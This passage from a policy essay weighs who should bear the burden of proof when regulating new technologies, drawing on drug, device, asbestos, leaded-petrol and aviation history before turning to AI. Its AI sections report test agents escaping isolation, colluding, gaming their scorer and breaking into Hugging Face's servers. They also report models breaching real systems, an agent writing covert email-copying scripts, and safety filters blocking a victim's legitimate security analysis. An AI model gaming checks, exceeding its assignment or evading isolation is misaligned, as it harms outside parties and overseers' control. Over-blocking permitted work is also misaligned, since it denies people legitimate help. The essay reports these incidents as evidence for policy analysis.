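The exact thresholds depend on assumptions about how often new drugs work, how large their benefits are and how bad their side effects can be. The model also gives little weight to later effects. If a quarter of useless drugs reached the market, doctors would find it harder to know what to prescribe, and companies might have less reason to look for something better. The FDA is also more flexible than a single number implies, since it has faster procedures for serious diseases and can consider evidence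 beyond the main trial.

The company bears the burden of proof at every threshold in this study, so the losses come entirely from the standard of proof. The study also undermines the idea that the FDA is simply too cautious, since a uniform standard can be too strict for some products and too lax for others. This weakens the case for requiring the same level of proof for every product in an industry.

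### Medical devices in lighter classes

Medical devices show what happens when a government relaxes its requirements. The FDA puts devices in three classes. For most Class III devices, such as heart valves, the maker needs full approval based on evidence that the device is safe and effective. For most Class II devices, the maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers can usually sell Class I devices, such as bandages, without asking the FDA first.

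In *Regulating the Innovators* (2022), the economist Parker Rogers compared types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a less strictly regulated class with similar types that it hadn't moved. After the change, companies produced more and better inventions in those areas. More firms entered the market, and small and inexperienced firms responded especially strongly. Medical procedures that used the devices also became cheaper.

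Rogers didn't find a measurable increase in serious injuries and deaths from defective devices, and for some types they fell. His explanation is that lighter approval can expose a company to more lawsuits. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2008, a manufacturer whose device has gone through full federal approval can defeat many claims under state law. A manufacturer without that protection has more reason to make its device safe. This fits Shavell's test well, because a patient can often identify the maker of a faulty device and the maker can usually afford to pay.

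The main limitation is that the FDA chose which devices to move, presumably ones it had come to understand and considered fairly safe. The results therefore don't show that the agency could relax its rules for a new kind of heart valve. Hospitals and companies also fail to report many injuries, so Rogers could have missed a small increase.

A device that moves from Class III to Class II still needs clearance, so the gain comes from a lower standard and a quicker review. When a device moves from Class II to Class I, its maker usually no longer has to show anything before selling it. Among these studies, the evidence on this second move comes closest to measuring the drawbacks of the burden of proof itself. For familiar devices with traceable harms, removing that burden seems to have done more good than harm.

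### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified crop that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists announced it in 2000, hoping to reduce blindness and death among poor children. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of delays in introducing it. They assumed that farmers could have been growing a good version soon after 2000, but the first version contained little beta-carotene, and breeders later had trouble with yields. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the approval in 2024 because it wasn't satisfied that the rice was safe. The avoidable harm came mainly from delay and litigation, and the court made it worse by demanding greater scientific certainty.

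### Apps after Europe's data protection law

A rule can also be expensive when it doesn't require companies to get permission in advance. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, a company that handles personal data can in most cases launch a product without asking a regulator first. But it must have a legal basis for handling the data and be able to show that it complies, and a serious violation can cost it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

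Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

The new apps that were never released could matter more than the ones that left, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. Suppose one app in a thousand becomes a hit and nobody knows in advance which one. If the number of new apps falls from 100,000 to 50,000, users lose about 50 hits. Janssen and colleagues built this uncertainty into an economic model. They estimate that in the long run the law reduces both the use of apps and the benefit people get from them by about a third.

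That last figure is less certain than the counts of apps. The GDPR affected almost the whole market at once, so the researchers had no comparable group of unaffected apps and relied heavily on comparing the periods before and after. Google was also removing low-quality apps during those years. The long-run estimate depends on the model being right about how developers decide whether to enter the market.

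The study also doesn't show whether the law was worth having, because it doesn't measure the value of privacy. The researchers infer an app's benefit from how much people use it. If people don't know that a flashlight app is selling their location, they will use it as if it were harmless, and the researchers will count its disappearance as a loss. Users might have avoided some of the missing apps if they had known more about them. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that any gains in privacy came with a substantial loss of innovation.

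The decline was probably caused by the cost of meeting the standard, uncertainty about what it required, and the threat of a large fine. Waiting for approval can't explain it, since most apps didn't need any. The GDPR does make companies keep evidence of compliance, so the burden of proof may have added to the cost, but the study can't separate the effect of that paperwork from the effect of the restrictions on using data.

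### French firms just below the threshold

Lawmakers often exempt small firms from regulations to protect them. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen examined a side effect of such exemptions in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021). When a French company reached 50 employees, it had to create a works council, share profits with its staff and follow stricter procedures for dismissing groups of workers. A company with 49 employees therefore had a strong reason not to grow.

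Innovation is one way to grow, so these firms should also have had less reason to innovate. The researchers matched company records with patents and found that the share of firms that innovated dropped just below the threshold. They also found that when demand in a firm's export markets rose for reasons outside its control, most firms innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. This second test is more convincing because it compares how firms reacted to similar increases in demand.

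Aghion and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4 per cent. The rules discouraged small improvements but had little effect on major inventions. A firm just below the threshold has no use for an invention that would let it hire two more people, but one that would let it grow to 500 employees is still worth pursuing. The 5.4 per cent estimate is less certain than the pattern around the threshold, and it leaves out any benefits to workers.

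These were employment laws, and firms didn't have to prove that anything was safe. The cost came from how much the rules required and from the requirements starting all at once. A law that exempts smaller AI developers could have a similar effect if many firms are close to the cut-off. Phasing in the law's duties, or basing them on a model's danger instead of the company's size, could avoid much of the problem.

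## What late rules cost, and where proof before use worked

Rules can also come too late. For much of the twentieth century, companies could sell a new material until somebody else proved that it did harm. Asbestos and leaded petrol are two of the best-documented examples of the damage this allowed. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers asbestos, and its 2013 sequel of the same name covers leaded petrol. For the first volume, the agency asked experts on each hazard to date the early warnings and trace how people responded to them.

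### Asbestos

Large-scale mining of asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire, began in Canada in 1879. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* dates the first warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the sharp, glass-like dust was injuring workers. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient who said he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took more trouble over dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry didn't recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. Factory inspectors looked again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers had seen enough evidence to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

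Proof came in 1930, when a government study of 363 asbestos workers found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them and in 66 per cent of those who had done the work for at least twenty years. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought just two prosecutions before 1969. By 1964 most experts also accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. Britain adopted a complete ban in 1998, a century after Deane's report, and the European Union followed.

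Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the EU over the following decades. Earlier action would have prevented only some of these deaths, since the estimate covers all the harm from past use. A Dutch study for the campaign group Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. The benefit of an earlier ban depends on what builders would have used instead. Asbestos insulation prevented some deaths from fire, and *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that the material could save more lives than it endangered. But some American oil refineries were already using mineral wool in the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s.

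Putting the burden of proof on the mining companies in 1879 would not have been enough by itself, because mesothelioma appears about forty years after first exposure and a five-year trial would have found no cancer. The delay also made later improvements in dust control hard to judge. Firms could blame current deaths on old conditions, and nobody could show for another twenty to forty years whether the new conditions were safe. A duty to show safety would have had to continue after sales began, with companies following their workers' health. After 1931, when the government had accepted that the dust was dangerous, weak standards and poor enforcement did more harm than the question of who had the burden of proof.

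### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop its engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound in the fuel solved the problem. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service of a "serious menace to the public health". Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously, although it had no experimental data. In 1924 five workers at one plant died of lead poisoning within a week, some after violent hallucinations, and New York State banned the fuel.

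Participants at the Surgeon General's May 1925 conference on leaded gasoline argued about the burden of proof. A doctor who had treated the workers wanted the fuel kept from the public until somebody had conclusively shown it wasn't poisonous. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, asked whether the country should give up an "apparent gift of God" because some animals had died in experiments. Ethyl then stopped sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

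For a few months, leaded petrol had to wait for evidence. But the committee had only seven months to study 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, which put the burden of proof back on those who wanted one. It also warned that longer exposure might cause disease and asked for more research. The government never did that research, and for the next forty years the industry paid for all the studies of the additive.

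The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe's comparison group had been exposed too, because modern bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than pre-industrial ones. This history supports Wiener's argument that developers should have to produce evidence, but it also shows why someone else should check their methods.

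The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973. Lead producers sued and won, then lost on appeal in 1976, when the court held that action under the Clean Air Act should come before the harm. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Environmental History dates the disappearance of leaded petrol from the American market to 1986, though the formal ban for road vehicles came only in 1996.

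The Nation, an American magazine, estimated that leaded petrol exposed about 68 million young children to toxic amounts of lead between 1927 and 1987. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben calculated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. The total is uncertain because they had to infer blood lead levels for the decades before national surveys, and because paint and water pipes also exposed children to lead.

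Delaying leaded petrol would probably have sacrificed little. Midgley himself drove a car on a blend of petrol and alcohol in 1921 and praised its performance, although he thought alcohol made from farm waste would cost too much. In 1933 tests, a 20 per cent alcohol blend performed almost as well as leaded petrol. In the formula given earlier, a good substitute keeps *B* (the benefit lost by waiting) small, so even a modest probability of harm would have justified holding leaded petrol back.

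### Thalidomide in the United States

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries later prescribed it for morning sickness. In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer at the FDA, found the safety evidence inadequate. Each time the company sent more, she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the agency's sixty-day deadline for objecting.

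In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in long-term users of thalidomide. She also asked the company for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

About 10,000 babies harmed by thalidomide were born worldwide, roughly half of them in West Germany. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States. Some of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad, and others had received it in loosely supervised trials, for which Richardson-Merrell had sent samples to more than 1,000 American doctors. At West Germany's rate, the United States, with more than three times the population, would have had about 16,000 cases. The real number would probably have been lower, because many Germans bought thalidomide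 without a prescription.

Kelsey didn't know that thalidomide caused birth defects. She only needed a reasonable doubt, which the company had to resolve. If she had needed to prove harm, a few reports of nerve damage would probably not have been enough. But the decisive evidence came from countries that had let patients take the drug. If every government had waited, doctors might have discovered the danger only in trials. The usual animal tests of the time might have missed it, because companies didn't routinely test drugs on pregnant animals and thalidomide has little effect on the offspring of rats and mice.

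### How an airliner gets its certificate

Aviation has combined proof before use with enormous growth. The United States has required type certificates, which approve a design, since the late 1920s. For an airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now uses roughly this procedure:

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA decides which safety rules cover the design. If a feature is so new that no rule fits it, the agency writes special conditions.
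2. The manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, for example by calculation, laboratory test or test flight.
3. It carries out the work. The wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and a full cabin must empty within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked.
4. FAA staff, or people to whom the agency has delegated the task, check the results. The manufacturer certifies that it has complied, and the FAA issues the type certificate.
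5. The FAA separately approves the production system and the individual aircraft. Once they are in service, the manufacturer must report serious defects, and the agency can order repairs or ground the fleet.

The standard of proof depends on how bad a failure would be. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which means less than about one in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from a rough historical calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that a design might have a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each one only a hundredth of that risk.

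No manufacturer can test this directly, because a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation badly underestimates the risk if one fault can disable both sensors, or if the system relies on only one.

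Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that an airline passenger's risk of being killed fell about 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Certification can't explain all of this improvement, because manufacturers already bore the burden of proof in 1968. It must have come from changes such as tighter standards, better engines, pilot training and the investigation of crashes.

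Amateur-built aircraft, which need no type certificate, offer a rough comparison with certified ones. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that they made up nearly 10 per cent of the country's private and other non-airline fleet in 2011 but accounted for 21 per cent of its fatal accidents. This suggests that certification helps, but people who build their own aircraft may also fly differently from other pilots.

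### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it lets qualified employees of manufacturers approve much of the work on its behalf. A unit inside Boeing began doing this for the company's aircraft in 2009. Boeing paid the unit's members, who were responsible for most of the detailed approvals by the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on a reading from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within about four seconds, so it didn't classify such a failure as catastrophic. This allowed the design to meet a lower standard of proof. A 2020 investigation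 by a committee of the US House of Representatives found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic, and that Boeing hadn't told the FAA.

Boeing also had a strong financial reason to present the MAX as a small change from earlier models. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't know that the company had made the system much more powerful. Among employees who acted for the FAA and responded to a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent reported undue pressure.

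In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off the MCAS software on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing fixed the software. It reminded pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. An Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed another 157 people. Two days later, after several other countries had grounded the MAX, the FAA said it still had no basis for doing so. It grounded the aircraft the next day, and the MAX stayed out of American service for 20 months.

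Boeing formally bore the burden of proof during certification, but its own employees judged much of the evidence, and the FAA didn't know enough to challenge them. Once the aircraft was certified, the burden in practice moved to whoever wanted to ground it. The FAA had also delegated work during the decades when flying became safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. Delegation became dangerous when the company withheld information and its employees couldn't safely object. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over these employees and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

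### Counting false alarms

Supporters of permissionless innovation can answer these examples with cases in which governments worried about risks that turned out not to be real. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner set out to count such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner), written for the agency's 2013 volume, describes the work in more detail. The researchers searched books, articles and websites for claims of overregulation and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from a few authors, including Wildavsky.

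They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk didn't exist. They relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national ones, and then on the scientific literature. A tally of their full list gives these results:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
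| **Evidence still unsettled** | 32 | Mobile phones |
| **Real risk** | 28 | Acid rain |
| **Alarm without regulation** | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine |
| **Critics considered only some of the risks** | 7 | Nuclear power |
| **Reducing one risk could increase another** | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| **Genuine false alarm** | 4 | Saccharin |

The four genuine false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the FDA's reluctance to allow irradiated food, a mass vaccination against swine flu, and the planting of extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Only the first two restricted a product. The swine flu campaign shows that precautions can cause deaths. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came, and by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths.

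Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers and that fear of them is misplaced. Their count is too weak to support this. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they labelled some highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Their definition of a false alarm also puts the burden of proof on anyone who alleges one, because unsettled cases don't count. If all 32 unsettled cases involved regulation and turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

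In an opinion piece published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance objects that Hansen and Tickner's study leaves out alarms that never led to regulation. Such alarms can do harm, as when British parents refused the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine. But Hansen and Tickner were studying mistakes by regulators, so leaving these cases out was reasonable. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. The study shows that many popular examples of overregulation are doubtful, but it can't show how often regulators overreact.

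### Why lists of failures can mislead

Collections of missed dangers have the opposite bias. The European Environment Agency describes its 2001 cases as well-known hazards, and hazards become well known partly because they turn out to be real. After a disaster, a historian can nearly always find somebody who predicted it. To judge whether governments should have listened, we also need to count the warnings about harms that never happened.

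Suppose scientists issue warnings about 1,000 new products, and 40 turn out to be seriously harmful. A book about those 40 would describe an ignored warning in every case, although only 4 per cent of the warnings were right. By the earlier formula, holding back all 1,000 products would be worthwhile only if the average harm were more than 24 times the average benefit lost. That might be true for asbestos but might not be for an ordinary food additive.

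Nobody can directly see the victims of a drug lag or the disasters that a rule prevents, so researchers have to estimate both. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that controls on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, prevented 20 million skin cancers, but nobody can identify the people who would have had them. Thalidomide is unusual because the harm in other countries showed what would probably have happened without the rule.

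A fair comparison would begin with a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every product that drew a serious scientific warning in a given decade. Researchers would use the same standard of evidence for false alarms and missed dangers. They would compare similar places with different rules, follow people long enough for slow diseases to appear, and include the benefits and harms of substitutes. They would also need to measure the size of each mistake because, as the National Academies point out, hazards are seldom simply present or absent. Finally, they would need to separate the effects of the burden of proof from those of the standard of proof, who judges the evidence, and how well the rules are enforced.

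Rogers's study of medical devices comes closer to this than any list of famous cases, but its method works for common injuries, not for rare catastrophes. If a technology had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in each country in each decade, a researcher who followed ten countries for a century would have more than a one in three chance of seeing none.

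## Whether enough danger has been shown to shift the burden

The historical record can't settle how often a new technology causes a rare catastrophe, so people who want special rules for AI need evidence about AI itself. They disagree about whether they should have to supply that evidence.

In a 2023 online debate about a proposed pause on frontier AI, one participant argued that critics have to make their case first. This participant said societies had let inventors proceed with nearly every technology and added controls only after seeing harm, as with DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos, so anyone who wanted to treat AI differently should explain why. Another replied that the makers of houses, bridges, electronics and toys already have to get their products certified. The first participant answered that those rules came after decades of experience with the products.

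A third participant argued that critics had already met their burden by showing that AI could be dangerous in principle, and that each developer should now have to show that its own model is safe. The participant compared this to nuclear weapons, whose makers should have had to show that an accident was unlikely once the theoretical case for danger was clear, even before Hiroshima. The sceptic thought this made sense, but said it supported an approval process for individual models more than a general pause.

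It matters which of these arguments a law relies on. If makers always bear the burden of proof, the law needs no evidence about AI, and the same rule would have applied to the light bulb. If critics bore the burden and have met it, Thierer's presumption in favour of innovation still holds for everything else. Developers then have to answer only for the dangers critics have shown, and that duty should lapse if the evidence is discredited.

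European discrimination law already works in this second way. A worker has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. The burden shifts because the employer has most of the evidence. For AI, critics would similarly need to show enough to raise a reasonable question about danger, which is much less than showing that a disaster will happen.

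### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important evidence is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around those controls, ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. The agents later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

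No human directed the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. They tried to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but continued anyway. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's scoring program didn't make the check they were trying to defeat.

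OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant that activity was, and testing resumed. OpenAI noticed the later activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

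This is a problem for Huang's view that developers should judge for themselves when a product is safe, since a leading developer didn't know what its own models were doing. It is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption to give society time to adapt, because the main model involved was an internal prototype that no customer had adopted.

The incident is weaker evidence about the products people can buy. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers, and its technical report claims that its production safeguards would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI was judging its own system, and METR didn't check the report's claims. METR's own findings are also limited, because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

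Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months, and could then recruit more capable models to it. Her evidence for growing scale and cooperation is strong, but the percentage is hard to interpret because these agents were trying to pass a test rather than gain power over people, and nobody knows how difficult the remaining steps are.

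Readers of her essay asked why OpenAI hadn't disconnected the test computers from the internet. If that would have prevented the attack, a rule requiring developers to isolate tests might be enough for this kind of case. That rule would help less after release, when customers want agents that can use the internet.

Stuart Russell considers the incident a significant loss of control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports him saying that such events have so far occurred in cyberspace but could easily occur in financial markets. It also reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that definition, OpenAI temporarily lost control.

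### Breaches in misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic went through its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that Anthropic found this in six of 141,006 test runs, and that four of the six affected the same organisation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out of it.

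Six in 141,006 runs is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but it is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has the opportunity to do harm. If only 1,000 of those runs had an open connection, the rate among them would be 0.6 per cent. Using the figure to argue for or against regulation therefore requires knowing how many runs had an open connection.

Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Meta has said that one of its models hacked a real system before release. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them.

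Sceptics can fairly say that a badly configured test doesn't show that a model can defeat good isolation. But it does show what a model may do when isolation fails, and how often skilled companies make such mistakes. An aviation investigator wouldn't disregard a crash because a mechanic had left out a bolt, but would ask whether the airline could show that its maintenance was reliable.

### The Critical designation

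OpenAI has also concluded that one of its models has a dangerous capability. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, includes a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached that level. By 1 September it believed that Astra had, making Astra the first model OpenAI had put at this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them against many well-defended systems, without a human directing each stage.

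The designation describes what Astra can do and doesn't require that it has harmed anybody. OpenAI also wrote the threshold and judged the results itself. A company might exaggerate such a finding to advertise its model or to encourage rules that hurt smaller rivals, as Andreessen suspects. But this finding also burdened OpenAI, whose framework requires stronger safeguards at the Critical level, both during development and before release.

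In Karnofsky's terms, OpenAI has announced that its model reached the trigger for cyberattacks. That makes it hard for the company to argue that critics must still show the danger exists. The remaining dispute is about whether the safeguards work and who should decide that.

Those safeguards cause false alarms of their own. OpenAI warned that they might mistake legitimate activity, including work unrelated to security, for misuse and interrupt it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Similar restrictions had already hindered Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. When its security team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, The Record reported.

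### What the evidence doesn't show

Nobody has traced a catastrophe to a frontier model. Even at Hugging Face, the company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or the software it supplies to others. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a forecast that can later be checked.

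People may also blame AI for harm it didn't cause. In November 2026 technical failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration. The US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible, although he was 98 per cent certain that the failures weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations, including a router installation and a software bug. If suspicion alone could shift the burden of proof to AI developers, these failures might have shifted it.

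Public alarm isn't proof either. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Legislators can learn from such polls how much risk people will accept, but the polls are a poor guide to how large the risk is. In many countries, for example, more people think genetically modified foods are unsafe than safe, despite a strong scientific consensus that they are safe.

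*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the best direct test of whether models help novices with dangerous biology, gave a mostly reassuring result. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

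With so few successes, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. A rough calculation gives a 95 per cent margin of about seven and a half percentage points either side of the difference, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate or making no difference. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

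The trial also used models from mid-2025, and more capable ones have appeared since, so its null result doesn't show that newer models are safe. But it does show that high scores on written biology questions don't prove danger, because models were already doing well on those at the time. Critics who rely on such scores still have to show that the models' knowledge helps people do laboratory work.

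The evidence is therefore uneven. For cyberattacks and for keeping agents under control during testing, critics have shown enough to justify asking developers for evidence of safety. For biological weapons, they have a plausible mechanism and an inconclusive experiment. For human extinction, they have arguments, plus incidents that make some of the early steps more believable. This evidence gives good support to a law that shifts the burden for cyberattacks, but it doesn't justify shifting the burden for every harm AI might do.

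### How much evidence to demand

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments can easily demand too much evidence before regulating AI. A high standard of evidence, they say, makes governments systematically neglect risks that are new, diffuse or hard to study in favor of harms that are easy to count. They also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s.

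Those comparisons are selective, as any list of famous failures is, since people also demanded evidence about dangers that turned out to be imaginary. The argument about incentives is stronger. If a government can't act without evidence, and the company that holds the evidence doesn't have to disclose it, the company benefits from keeping everyone ignorant. Casper and colleagues therefore think regulation should first aim to find out more, and they list 15 goals that would help, such as documentation, incident reporting and access for outside researchers.

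Outside investigations like the Hugging Face one are far from normal practice. METR gained access because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR later argued that a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. A government that had to prove danger would need much the same access.

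Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues reached a similar position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, which *Science* published in 2025. They want policymakers to rely on evidence and to adopt policies that produce more of it. Their proposals include encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring more disclosure about safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and protecting independent researchers from legal retaliation.

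Developers would have to hand over information, but they would still be allowed to release their models by default. Narayanan and Kapoor support many of the same measures, so people can agree on them without agreeing about the danger. The approach works for harms that give some warning and appear on a small scale first, but it fails if the earliest clear evidence is a catastrophe.

### Whether estimates of extinction count as evidence

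Advocates often cite numerical estimates to show that critics have met their burden. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to such figures because there are no past cases to count and nobody has a well-tested theory from which to deduce the probability, of the kind astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path. That leaves only personal judgement. In one large 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with an excellent record put it at 0.38 per cent.

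A forecaster's good record doesn't help much here, because forecasters build their reputations on questions about elections and prices, where events are common enough for their errors to show. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 independent disasters a 1 per cent chance and another gives each 0.1 per cent. Even if the first is exactly right, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the disasters will happen, in which case the second will look slightly better.

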